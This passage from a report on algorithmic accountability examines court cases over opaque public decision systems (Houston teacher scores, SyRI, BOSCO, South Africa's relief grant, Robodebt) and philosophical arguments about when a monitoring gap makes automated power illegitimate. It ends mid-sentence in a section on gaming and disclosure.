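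An Austrian court soon enforced these principles, ordering a credit agency on 28 May 2025 to provide a proper explanation within four weeks, as Rijo reports. The EU court's ruling in CK's case had come more than five years after the Austrian court first decided in her favour.

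## What happened when public agencies could not account for their systems?

Unlike a bank that misjudges its borrowers, a public agency that wrongly refuses a benefit usually saves money, at least at first, and the person it refuses has nowhere else to apply. Pressure to check a public system therefore comes mostly from outside, often from a court. Agencies in Houston, the Netherlands, Spain, South Africa and Australia have all lost in court or settled over an automated system. Lack of transparency was the reason in only some of these cases, and they do not show how many similar systems never reach court.

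### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved. SAS, a private software company, calculated the scores with a product called EVAAS. Roughly, the software compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the difference is. A teacher whose result was below −2 got the lowest of five ratings.

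A teacher whose pupils fell 3 points short of average progress would be rated "below" if the standard error was 1.6 (−3 / 1.6 ≈ −1.9), but "well below" if it was 1.4 (−3 / 1.4 ≈ −2.1). Teachers could not calculate either the progress figure or the standard error themselves.

A low rating could end a teacher's career. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the school district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined effectiveness by these scores. Between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014. The school district argued that the score was only one factor in a dismissal hearing, but the judge did not believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore it.

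SAS kept its code and methods secret from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted that it did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them. Their expert witness saw far more of the code than any teacher could, and still failed to reproduce the scores.

Even a proven mistake was hard to correct. The district told teachers that correcting one score would mean paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's score. The judge concluded that a teacher could not be sure of one score without access to the data behind all of them.

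The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014. The US Constitution entitles a public employee with a protected job to due process, which includes reasons for a dismissal that are detailed enough to reveal any error. The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. The controllers had learned how the laboratory worked and had questioned its director, but no sample remained for them to retest. An appeal court had found this unfair, and the judge thought the teachers were in the same position.

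That was the teachers' only claim to survive. They had also argued that the scores were too biased and erratic to be a rational measure of teaching. Education Week (2017) reports that teachers of high-achieving pupils and of pupils learning English were among those at risk of lower scores. But the judge held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", even ones that achieve little. The district might therefore have won, even with equally poor scores, if teachers had been able to check the arithmetic.

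The court refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial, but this was not a final ruling against the district. The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals and pay $237,000 in legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

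SAS did not have to reveal anything. The judge wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. A public agency can therefore be barred from using a product even when the vendor is entitled to keep its workings secret.

### The Dutch fraud model

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, let Dutch public bodies combine their records to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Municipalities, the tax authority and other agencies could ask the social affairs minister to run it on a particular area. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including data on work, taxes, property and housing. If the system flagged someone as worth investigating, a "risk report" could stay on a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it.

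The government told the court that SyRI gave points for each sign of possible fraud, with more points for rarer signs, and flagged people whose total reached a cut-off. One example was a person who claimed social assistance as a single householder but claimed a healthcare allowance for a married couple. The government would not disclose the actual signs, points or cut-off because it feared people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

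People in a SyRI area had little chance of finding out that the system had flagged them, or why. The government announced each project in its official gazette but had no duty to notify the people whose data it used. Those people could ask to see the register of risk reports, but few would think to ask without knowing that a report existed.

The judges also had little information about how SyRI worked. Campaigners described it as a dragnet that used deep learning, a type of machine learning whose results are often hard to explain. The government said it was a simple decision tree that compared existing records. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges wrote that they could not tell whether the government's description was correct. They assumed for the case that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the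 law would allow it.

The court ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a pressing need and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves, but it found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The government had run SyRI only in areas it considered problem districts. The court did not think this was necessarily disproportionate, but it saw a risk that SyRI would unintentionally make biased links, for example to poverty or an immigrant background, because it could process large amounts of data and used risk profiles. Without access to the model, nobody could judge whether the safeguards against this were adequate.

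The government pointed out that staff looked for false positives before they made the final selection. This did not satisfy The Hague District Court, because the way staff made that selection was also secret. Human review may well have prevented some mistakes, but the judges could not check whether it had.

A second ground for the ruling was that no independent body had to decide in advance whether a project needed to link so many files. Each agency judged only whether its own data was necessary, and the group that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

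The court objected to the lack of insight into the fraud model without "further legal safeguards to compensate", but it did not say that the public must always see such a model. A government might therefore be able to keep some details secret if an independent expert could inspect them. The court refused to order the release of the models, partly because the campaigners could seek them through a separate procedure. It also did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. The government did not appeal.

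### The code behind a Spanish electricity discount

Spain's *bono social* is a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. People apply to their electricity company, which enters their details into a government program called BOSCO. The program checks official records and returns a green or red flag, and the company has to follow the result. Rejected applicants cannot get a reason from BOSCO.

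BOSCO applies published rules on who qualifies rather than learning from data, so anyone can look up what it is meant to do. But outsiders could not see whether its code followed those rules. Suppose the law gives a discount to households with an income of up to €15,000, but a programmer writes "less than 15,000" in the code. A household on exactly €15,000 would get a red flag, while anyone reading a general description of the software would still read that it applies the legal limit.

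Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom that monitors public institutions, requested BOSCO's source code in 2018. The government's transparency council granted it the technical specification and test results, but not the code. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* reports that the organisation revealed in 2019 that errors in BOSCO were denying the discount to people who qualified. In court, Civio said the program wrongly refused some widows and required large families to give a form of consent that the rules did not call for.

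Two lower courts sided with the government, which argued that the code was its intellectual property and that publishing it would help hackers. Spain's Supreme Court overturned those decisions in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) and held that Civio had a right to the code. The court said a description of how BOSCO worked was not enough, because only the code could show exactly whether the program obeyed the law. The judges added that an automated system repeats an error in every similar case, and that no independent authority was checking such programs.

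The court agreed with the government that the state owned the copyright, but thought this mattered less for a program that the state had created to serve the public and did not need to sell. It also accepted that releasing source code can make a program's weaknesses more dangerous. But that is true of any software, so if it were enough to justify refusal, no one could ever obtain a public program's code. The government could reduce the risk of misuse by, for example, making Civio sign a confidentiality agreement.

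This is consistent with the EU court's ruling in CK's case, which held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation. CK wanted to know why a company had refused her, so she needed an explanation she could understand. Civio needed the code because it wanted to test whether a program treated everyone correctly.

The Spanish ruling was about access to information. It did not decide whether BOSCO had misapplied the law or give anyone a discount. At the end of 2025, Civio was still waiting for the code, seven years after asking for it.

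### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, for working-age adults with little or no income. By 2025 it paid 370 rand a month to people with less than 624 rand a month to live on. People had to apply online. The social security agency then automatically compared applicants' details with government databases and checked how much money had entered their bank accounts.

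A check of someone's bank account can count the money accurately and still misjudge their income. Suppose a woman with no job receives 700 rand from her sister to help pay for a funeral. The check finds an amount above the limit, and the agency refuses her grant for that month. She may know why, because the agency tells applicants when it has found another source of income. But the system treats a single gift as income and gives her little chance to explain.

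The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the scheme in the High Court in Pretoria, which ruled in their favour on 23 January 2025. The court found that online-only applications shut out people without a suitable phone or internet access, and that the automated checks and a broad definition of income excluded people who were entitled to help. It also objected to the restrictions on evidence in appeals and ordered the government to plan for increases in the grant and the income limit.

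The court relied mainly on the constitutional right to social assistance. Publishing all of the agency's software would not have solved the problem, because the rules themselves excluded people in need. Within weeks, the government applied for leave to appeal. Under South African law, such an application normally suspends a court's order, so the ruling did not immediately change how the agency checked applicants.

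### Robodebt

Australians who receive unemployment benefit report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on what they earned in those two weeks. The tax office has income figures from employers, but these usually cover a year or much of one. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began developing a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared the two sets of records. If the records did not match, the department asked the person to explain the difference, often several years later. If the person did not reply or could not find old payslips, the software spread the tax-office figure evenly over the period and used the result to calculate a debt.

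Suppose a man earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. He then loses his job and claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, when he earns nothing. The software divides his income by all 26 fortnights in the year:

13,000 / 26 = 500

It therefore treats him as if he had earned A$500 a fortnight, or A$250 a week, while he was unemployed. To keep the benefit rules simple, suppose that he received A$550 a fortnight and that the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The software would calculate a debt of

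(500 − 100) × 0.5 × 13 = A$2,600

He actually owes nothing.

Suppose a second man also earned A$13,000 in 13 fortnights, but claimed benefit during those fortnights and hid his wages. He would actually owe (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 × 13, or A$5,850. The software would bill him A$2,600, the same as the first man, because both men earned the same amount over the year. Averaging could therefore overcharge an honest person and undercharge a dishonest one.

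The calculation was simple, and judging whether it was legal required no knowledge of machine learning. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, considered the question before the scheme began. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that in late 2014 they advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

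In early 2015, officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would require new legislation. The proposal that later went to the Cabinet said no new legislation was needed. The commission found that Morrison had failed to ensure that the plan was lawful and that the Cabinet knew what it involved. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected the finding.

More warnings came from 2017, when members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals began to overturn debts based on averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and the government did not take the cases to a higher level, where a public ruling could have settled the question. In 2018 a law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The department left the advice as a draft, and the scheme continued.

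The government finally stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, had also concluded that it was unlawful. Later that month it conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid because an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The secrecy of the software was not a basis for the ruling.

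### Unable to see or unwilling to look?

An overseer is unable to see when they lack the information they need and could not reasonably get it, and unwilling to look when they have it, or could easily get it, but do not use it. Senior officials who knew about the legal advice on Robodebt were unwilling to look. They needed to act on that advice, not get a better explanation of the software.

People outside the departments could not see how the scheme worked. Early letters to benefit recipients did not make clear that the department would average their income. The commission also found that the two departments misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated complaints about the scheme in 2017. Officials who did not want to confront the problem therefore created a monitoring gap for the person meant to check their work.

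However, more openness about the calculation might not have ended the scheme much sooner. By 2017, journalists, campaigners and academics were publicly explaining what was wrong with averaging, but the government kept using it for almost three more years. Publishing the legal advice and the tribunal's decisions would probably have done more, because these showed that officials had been told the scheme might be illegal.

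In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement between the government and Robodebt's victims. He called the scheme a massive failure of public administration, but did not think the evidence before him showed that the government had known it was unlawful. He preferred to assume a blunder rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission had much more evidence because it could force departments to hand over internal documents and officials to testify. Its findings make it hard to believe that people at senior levels simply did not know the scheme was unlawful, though junior staff who processed the debts may never have heard of the legal advice.

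According to the 2021 judgment, the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it from some 381,000. Most of the settlement, which news reports often value at around A$1.8 billion, consisted of refunds of money the government should never have taken and about A$1 billion in debts that people no longer had to pay. The compensation was A$112 million, including legal costs, or less than A$300 for each person who had paid.

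The commission's evidence helped the victims' lawyers seek more compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval. That is more than four times the earlier sum, which suggests that the internal documents had greatly strengthened the victims' case.

### Which rulings depended on opacity?

One way to separate the five cases is to ask whether the agency could have avoided the ruling by revealing how its system worked:

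| Case | What people could not see | Main ground | Would openness have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | Teachers and the district could not see SAS's code or check the scores | Teachers could not show errors before losing their jobs | Probably, if teachers also got the data |
| SyRI | The public and the court could not see the risk model | Disproportionate intrusion into private life | Only partly, because independent review was also missing |
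| BOSCO | Applicants and Civio could not see the code | Right of access to public information | Yes |
| South African grant | Hidden workings were not the main problem | Right to social assistance | No |
| Robodebt | Recipients and the Ombudsman could not see the legal advice | No legal basis for debts based on averages | No |

Opacity was central in the first three cases, but the courts objected to it for different reasons. In Houston it prevented people from defending themselves, and in the SyRI case it prevented the judges from deciding whether an intrusion was justified. The Spanish court had to decide only whether the public could see the code, so BOSCO may otherwise turn out to apply the law correctly.

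Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an agency cannot check its system or chooses not to, because the system's secrecy gives the agency a good excuse. Houston could truthfully say that it did not have SAS's code, but it could have hired someone to check a sample of the pupil records behind the scores, and it did not. An overseer who suspects an agency of choosing not to check can start with the evidence that is easiest to examine, such as complaints, successful appeals and advice from the agency's own lawyers, all of which Australia's government had by 2017.

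## When does a monitoring gap make a system illegitimate?

Each of these courts applied a particular law, and an agency elsewhere might legally use a system that nobody can check. Philosophers and legal scholars have asked more generally whether that agency would still have a right to its power, which is a question about normative legitimacy. Many think opacity can weaken or destroy this right, but they disagree about who needs to be able to inspect a system and whether good results can make up for opacity.

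### Rule by algorithm

One of the best-known arguments concerns "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses the word for a system of government in which algorithms gather and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. Officials may still approve each decision. In outline, the argument is:

1. A public decision-making procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
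2. The more a government relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.
3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise depends on a mixed view of legitimacy, in which procedures and results both matter. Danaher rejects judging a court by results alone, since it could then treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. He also finds it unacceptable to consider only procedure, because a court could then keep a respectful procedure that clearly led to bad decisions.

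Danaher thinks that if a tax office uses software to choose whom to audit, taxpayers must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, not just know that it looks for likely tax evaders. People do not need to understand every technical detail. He illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each new item to any shelf with space. The workers know that this is efficient, but they cannot find anything without the software's directions.

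Amazon's managers can't follow what the warehouse system does, but they can tell whether it works by counting the parcels that contain the wrong item. This makes the warehouse a less worrying example than it looks. A taxpayer facing an unexplained audit has no similar count for judging whether the audit system works.

Danaher calls algocracy a threat but does not conclude that governments should abandon it. Algorithms can help them collect taxes that pay for public services, and may be less biased than officials. He also doubts that human review would remove the threat. The reviewers might not understand the software, and if only experts could understand it, everyone else would have to defer to them. Rule by the people who know most, or "epistocracy", has the same fault as algocracy if ordinary citizens cannot follow the experts' reasoning.

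*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) argues that opacity destroys legitimacy only when it leads to breaches of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. Volkov also doubts that an algorithm has such obligations in the way that a human ruler does. This doubt matters less for systems already in use, because the agency or bank that deploys them has obligations of its own. Answering Volkov's first point is harder, because it requires explaining what is wrong with a hidden system that never mistreats anyone.

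### Power that people can check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives the fullest answer. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Using power for good ends is not enough to make it acceptable, because it also matters how people use it and whether they are the right people to have it. The main argument has four steps:

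1. People who govern others in important matters must follow proper procedures and have the authority to govern.
2. They meet these standards only if the people they govern can find out whether they do.
3. Nobody can find this out unless those in power can explain how they make decisions.
4. Those in power must therefore be able to explain how they make decisions.

The second premise, which Lazar calls the publicity requirement, is the most open to dispute. To defend it, Lazar imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them in secret, and nobody keeps a record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, the constable cannot prove the appointment, and the passer-by has no reason to obey. The town has therefore failed to give the constables authority.

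This example shows that officials must be able to prove who appointed them, but not that they must also reveal how they reach their decisions. Lazar bases that second duty on the requirements of proper procedure, which include rules that people know in advance, similar treatment of similar cases and a chance to challenge a decision. People can hold an official to a rule only if they can tell whether the official followed it.

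Lazar also argues that a community governs itself less fully when it does not know why its representatives act as they do. Someone who bases every decision on a horoscope might do well by chance, but would have less control over their life than a person who made the same choices and understood them.

Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole, so they do not have to explain every decision to every person. But they must be able to provide enough information for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether the system is legitimate. For a benefits system, this might include the rules it applies, the data behind it, whether a trivial change in someone's record would reverse the result, and who is responsible for it. It would not usually include the mathematics of the model.

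*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* draws on work by Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, who make a similar argument about officials who apply the law. They think an official's decision is democratically legitimate only if it serves the lawmakers' aims, it rests on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case, and people can obtain those reasons. Machine learning can fail this standard because it judges people by their resemblance to past cases. For example, if police fined a woman because speeding drivers often own her model of car, the fine would not be based on anything she had done. If the software was also opaque, she might never learn why she was fined. But they would still let an agency use such software if the agency had publicly justified adopting it and people could appeal to a body that did not use machine learning.

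These arguments lead back to Volkov's challenge. Suppose an agency's secret software applies benefits law perfectly, but nobody can check this. If opacity matters only because it leads to breaches, the agency may have done nothing wrong. Lazar holds that the agency's power is still illegitimate, because being open to checking is part of what makes power legitimate. His view seems more convincing when the stakes are high. An airline that never inspects its planes wrongs its passengers even if every flight lands safely, because it exposes them to a danger it has not tried to rule out.

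### Arbitrary decisions

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness (2023), uses Creel and Hellman's distinction between two kinds of arbitrariness. One is inconsistency, as when two identical applicants get different answers because they saw different officers. This treats people differently for no reason and makes it hard for them to plan their lives. The other is a rule that a decision-maker applies consistently but cannot justify, as when a coach chooses runners by the colour of their shoes.

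Software can remove the first kind of arbitrariness while making the second worse. Suppose a coding error makes an agency's program refuse everyone whose reference number ends in 7. An auditor who ran the same applications twice would get the same answers and might conclude that the program was reliable. To find the fault, the auditor would have to read the rule or compare refusals by reference number. Hidden faults can last a long time. Barocas and his co-authors cite the hundreds of British postmasters convicted of theft or fraud over 20 years because of flawed software.

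Opacity and arbitrariness are separate problems, since the coach's rule would be just as arbitrary if he published it. The argument against opacity is therefore indirect. People are entitled to non-arbitrary decisions when the stakes are high, and a monitoring gap can prevent anyone from checking whether they get them.

### Why legitimacy comes before fairness

Even if a system is fair and accurate, whoever runs it may have no right to make the decisions. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives the example of someone who is excellent with money and has a friend who spends impulsively. This person would manage the friend's finances better than the friend does, but has no right to take them over.

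Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish legitimacy, which concerns whether someone may have power over others, from fairness, which concerns how they use it. As the example shows, being able to use power well does not entitle anyone to have it. They therefore conclude that critics should ask whether a decision-maker is entitled to its power before asking whether its system is fair. Otherwise, critics may help entrench a power that nobody granted.

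Automation raises a new question of legitimacy when it changes who has power or what they can do with it. An insurer that the law already allows to set premiums may not need new permission to automate them. By contrast, American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants, when deciding whether to detain them before trial. This gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over people's liberty that had previously belonged to the state. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued that AI raises no new question of legitimacy in a system that was already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that a new party has gained power over the defendant, whether or not the system has become more coercive.

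Stone and Mittelstadt consider three ways of making such power legitimate. Consent rarely works, because a defendant cannot refuse the score and may not know it exists. Reasons that every reasonable person would accept are too general to settle many practical questions, such as how many harmless people a court should detain to prevent one crime. They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which legislators and regulators set limits and leave technical decisions to experts.

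Publishing a program's code would therefore not give Northpointe a right to influence detention. But a monitoring gap can undermine a power that began legitimately. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that when someone grants power on condition that it is used fairly or for a certain purpose, using it otherwise is illegitimate. An overseer who cannot see the system may be unable to tell whether its deployer is meeting that condition.

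### When people cannot see the reasons

Abiri reaches a similar conclusion about accepted legitimacy in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. People accept power as rightful when they can see that it follows rules and rests on reasons they understand. They cannot see the reasons behind an opaque system's decisions, so even correct ones can look arbitrary. Abiri therefore treats opacity as a defect of legitimacy, not just a technical inconvenience. An agency could partly make up for it by stating in plain language what its system will and will not do, sending short letters that explain serious decisions, and letting people request a review.

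Experiments are needed to find out whether people stop accepting opaque systems. Secrecy can protect a reputation in the short term. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that the public thought well of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron until their misconduct came to light.

### Can good results justify power?

A patient choosing between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that works better for unknown reasons would sensibly choose the second. Someone might conclude that accuracy also matters more than explanation in automated decisions.

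Lazar replies that the same reasoning would excuse a wise and kind dictator. Medicine is also unusual because researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. By contrast, if a judge detains a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody can find out whether that defendant would have committed a crime if released.

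Defending a system by its results also requires evidence that it leaves people better off. NarxCare's overdose score still lacked that evidence in 2023. People who care only about results may not mind a secret formula, but they have good reason to object when nobody tracks its performance.

Results can also justify a particular use of power without making whoever holds it legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa's laws against murder. It was right that someone enforced them, but this did not give the regime a right to rule.

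Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, makes a more careful case for opaque systems. He first weakens Danaher's argument, so that people's inability to understand a decision counts against its legitimacy but does not settle the matter. He then compares several versions of an imaginary Queen Oona, who judges criminal cases. The percentages in this table are invented to show how the comparison works:

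| Version | Who decides | Correct verdicts | Can she fully explain them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-ideal queen | Oona, with ordinary human biases | 70% | Not reliably |
| Advisor | Oona, with advice from a sage who never gives reasons | 80% | No |
| Know-how | Oona, after long experience with the sage | 88% | No, some verdicts just feel right |
| Defer | Oona, who follows the sage whenever they disagree | 88% | No |

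Chomanski thinks most people would welcome the improvement from the advisor to the experienced queen, even though she cannot put her skill into words. If so, they should also welcome a queen who defers to the sage, because her verdicts are equally accurate and no harder to explain. The sage represents an opaque algorithm. Real algorithms do not always have such a clear advantage, and Chomanski acknowledges a dispute over whether COMPAS predicts reoffending better than untrained people. But he cites a large review that found statistical tools more accurate than professionals, even those who used the tools as an aid.

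The comparison shows that opacity alone does not necessarily make a system unacceptable. But Chomanski sets secrecy aside, and in his story trustworthy, independent auditors have already established how accurate the sage is, so there is no gap in monitoring the system's performance. Without the auditors, Oona would have no good reason to defer to the sage. The story also leaves out scale, because one sage advises one queen. Lazar points out that the head of Northpointe could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by changing one instruction to its engineers.

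Chomanski also doubts that most people would study an algorithm if they could. Understanding one takes time and money, and a single vote is unlikely to change anything. He compares publishing a technical explanation to holding a public meeting that people can reach only by helicopter. This is a good objection to treating published code as proof that the public understands a system. It is a weaker objection to requiring that some competent overseer understand it, because an overseer can do the work for everyone else.

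### Are human decisions any easier to see into?

Zerilli and colleagues (2019), whom both Chomanski and Lazar discuss, suggest that critics apply a double standard when they demand more transparency from machines than from people. There is evidence that people's explanations can be unreliable. In a study Chomanski describes, judges said they considered many factors when setting bail, always including the defendant's ties to the community, but they mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Researchers later found the same pattern elsewhere.

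The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, quoted by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, argues that institutions demand reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". A bank, for example, asks a loan officer for a written reason so that a manager can compare it with the file and an applicant can dispute it. The reason need not be a complete account of the officer's thinking.

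Barocas and his co-authors add that software is better compared with a bureaucracy than with an individual, because important decisions about credit, jobs and benefits seldom depend on one person's private judgement. Organisations set rules for their staff, keep records and allow appeals, and replacing the staff with software can remove these protections too. Lazar similarly points out that an institution can state what evidence it used, what procedure it followed and who was authorised to decide, without anyone having to find out what an official was thinking.

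This is a good answer to anyone who excuses a secret algorithm on the grounds that brains are secret too, but it does not show that human institutions meet the standard they set. Researchers compared the outcomes with the prosecutors' recommendations and found that the judges' official reasons were misleading. The same method works on software, and an overseer with access can also rerun a case with one fact changed, which is impossible with a judge. A fair comparison would therefore include the safeguards on both sides. A program that keeps no records is harder to check than a caseworker who takes notes, but one with good records and a proper appeal might be easier to check than a caseworker whose notes are vague.

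### Five conditions

The test below is this report's synthesis of these arguments, and none of the authors proposes it. A system loses its normative legitimacy through a monitoring gap when all five conditions are true:

1. The system exercises serious power over people who cannot easily avoid it.
2. A purpose or rule limits the deployer's authority.
3. An overseer needs the hidden fact to check that limit.
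4. No competent overseer can see the fact or an adequate substitute for it.
5. People cannot effectively contest errors and get them corrected.

The first condition follows Lazar's focus on important matters. "Serious" must include small effects that add up, because a platform that slightly demotes millions of posts can change a public debate without much harm to any one writer. Stone and Mittelstadt would object that even minor power over others needs justification, although they think consent can often provide it.

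The second condition assumes that the deployer had some authority to begin with. If Northpointe was never entitled to influence detention, making its code public would not have made its power legitimate, as Stone and Mittelstadt would insist. The test therefore misses some illegitimate systems. Robodebt's main fault, for example, was its lack of a legal basis rather than a monitoring gap.

Danaher and Lazar would both find the third condition too narrow, because they think understanding has value beyond catching breaches. Danaher wants citizens to be able to examine the factors in a decision because this respects them as equals. Lazar thinks a self-governing community should know its officials' reasons. The condition is still useful, because without it any hidden detail could make a system illegitimate, even one that doesn't affect the deployer's authority.

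Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the limit. Suppose an agency investigates 1,000 people with high fraud scores and finds 200 cases of fraud, then investigates 1,000 people at random and finds 20. Without knowing how the score works, an inspector can tell from these figures that it is useful for finding fraud. But if the law forbids the agency to select people by nationality, the inspector can't tell from the figures whether the agency has complied, since nationality might be one of the inputs. The inspector would need to see the inputs or test the score on pairs of claimants who differ only in nationality.

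Danaher would reject the fourth condition because it lets expert oversight preserve a system's legitimacy, and he fears rule by experts. Abiri would doubt that an inspection held in private could win public acceptance by itself. Lazar, however, would allow elected representatives to receive some explanations in private. Chomanski might say that good evidence of accuracy is an adequate substitute, but that is true only if the limit is about accuracy.

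Lazar would probably also reject the requirement that all five conditions be true, because the ability to challenge a decision is part of proper procedure. A system that experts could inspect would still be unacceptable if its victims had no way to correct mistakes. This is consistent with the test, under which the lack of an appeal is a separate fault that can make a system illegitimate even without a monitoring gap.

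An effective appeals process can make up for much of a system's opacity, but only if it reaches the people harmed by errors. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an assessor who recorded that a disabled person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. A reviewer who met that person could correct this immediately. But a patient whom care software wrongly leaves off a list may never know the list existed, and so will not appeal. In such cases, someone has to look for unreported errors.

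The test can condemn a system that has stayed within its limits by luck, so anyone who thinks that only actual breaches matter would reject it. A system can also fall between passing and failing, for example if its appeals process works for half the people who need it. Lazar and Chomanski both treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

### A spam filter and a secret fraud score

Consider an ordinary spam filter and a score that a benefits agency uses to decide whom to investigate for fraud. Suppose the agency shows the score's inputs and weights only to the team that runs it, and does not tell people it has flagged them.

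| Condition | Spam filter | Secret fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, hard-to-avoid power | Usually not, as users can check the junk folder or change provider | Yes, as claimants may lose income and have no other agency |
| Limited authority | Yes, it should remove only unwanted mail | Yes, benefits and discrimination law apply |
| Hidden fact needed | Rarely, as users can read the messages | Yes, the inputs may show unlawful selection |
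| No competent overseer or substitute | No, the provider can count errors | Yes, no independent body can inspect it |
| No effective correction | No, users can mark a message as wanted | Yes, people do not know what to dispute |

The spam filter may be as hard to understand as the fraud score, but it is still legitimate. That could change if a dominant email provider deleted suspicious messages before anyone saw them. Users could then no longer check the filter's decisions, and someone might miss a court date or a job offer without knowing why.

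The fraud score meets all five conditions, but the agency could change that without publishing the formula. A competent, independent inspector could check the formula and test its inputs for unlawful discrimination. Officials could also tell claimants what evidence they had found and let them respond and correct mistakes before stopping any payment. This is consistent with the Dutch court's objection to SyRI, which concerned missing safeguards as well as a lack of transparency.

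### How private firms differ from the state

A government agency is often the only place to get a benefit or a permit, so the first condition is easy to meet. Governments also often have a legal duty to act on a rational basis. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, drawing on Creel and Hellman, note that private firms generally have no such duty and may make badly reasoned or even arbitrary decisions. In theory, competitors with better methods should drive firms that decide badly out of business. Barocas and his coauthors still think that when the stakes are high, employers and lenders owe people some justification out of respect for those people's interests.

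Firms also have more freedom to choose their goals, which affects the second and third conditions. A bank that secretly ranks applicants by expected profit may be acting within its authority, provided it obeys the law and has not promised to do something else. A benefits agency that secretly ranked claimants by how much it could save by refusing them would defeat the scheme's purpose. The same kind of hidden target could therefore make the agency's system illegitimate but not the bank's.

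Some firms act for the state or alongside it. Lazar's example is online copyright, which governments have largely left platforms to enforce. Platforms risk penalties if they leave up pirated material, so they tend to remove too much, including lawful work. In effect, they rewrite the law without authority, and people may not notice unless the platforms explain what they remove and why. Court-like procedures can help with individual removals. Abiri points out that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions about posts, may improve how Meta uses its power but cannot justify Meta having so much of it.

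Lazar doubts that customers' agreement to the terms, which firms often cite in their defence, gives platforms much authority. Avoiding the digital world entirely means giving up too much to be a reasonable alternative, and data that one person agrees to share can reveal things about others who did not agree. Stone and Mittelstadt add that poor and marginalised people tend to have the fewest alternatives, so their consent is the least meaningful.

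Whether a private system meets the first condition therefore depends on the market as well as the firm. If one small lender uses a strange secret rule, a rejected applicant can try another lender. But if nearly every lender buys its scores from the same credit agency, the applicant will meet the same rule almost everywhere, and the agency's power over that person starts to resemble a government's.

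## When is an operator entitled to secrecy?

Some secrecy must be acceptable, because the benefits agency with the secret fraud score could repair its legitimacy without publishing the formula. Operators, meaning the vendors and deployers who build and run these systems, usually defend secrecy by arguing that people who know a rule may game it, meaning change their behaviour to get around it, and that competitors may copy it. Both can be real problems, but they are also convenient excuses for an operator with a bad system.

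### When people can game a rule

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming narrowly, as making oneself look more eligible than one is. A claimant who hides a second job is gaming. A claimant who learns that a gap in their records triggers a flag and sends in the missing payslip is correcting an error, and someone who pays off debts before applying for a loan has become a better borrower. All three people are responding to a rule they know, but only the one who is gaming makes the decisions worse.

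On their account, disclosure causes serious gaming only if four things are true:

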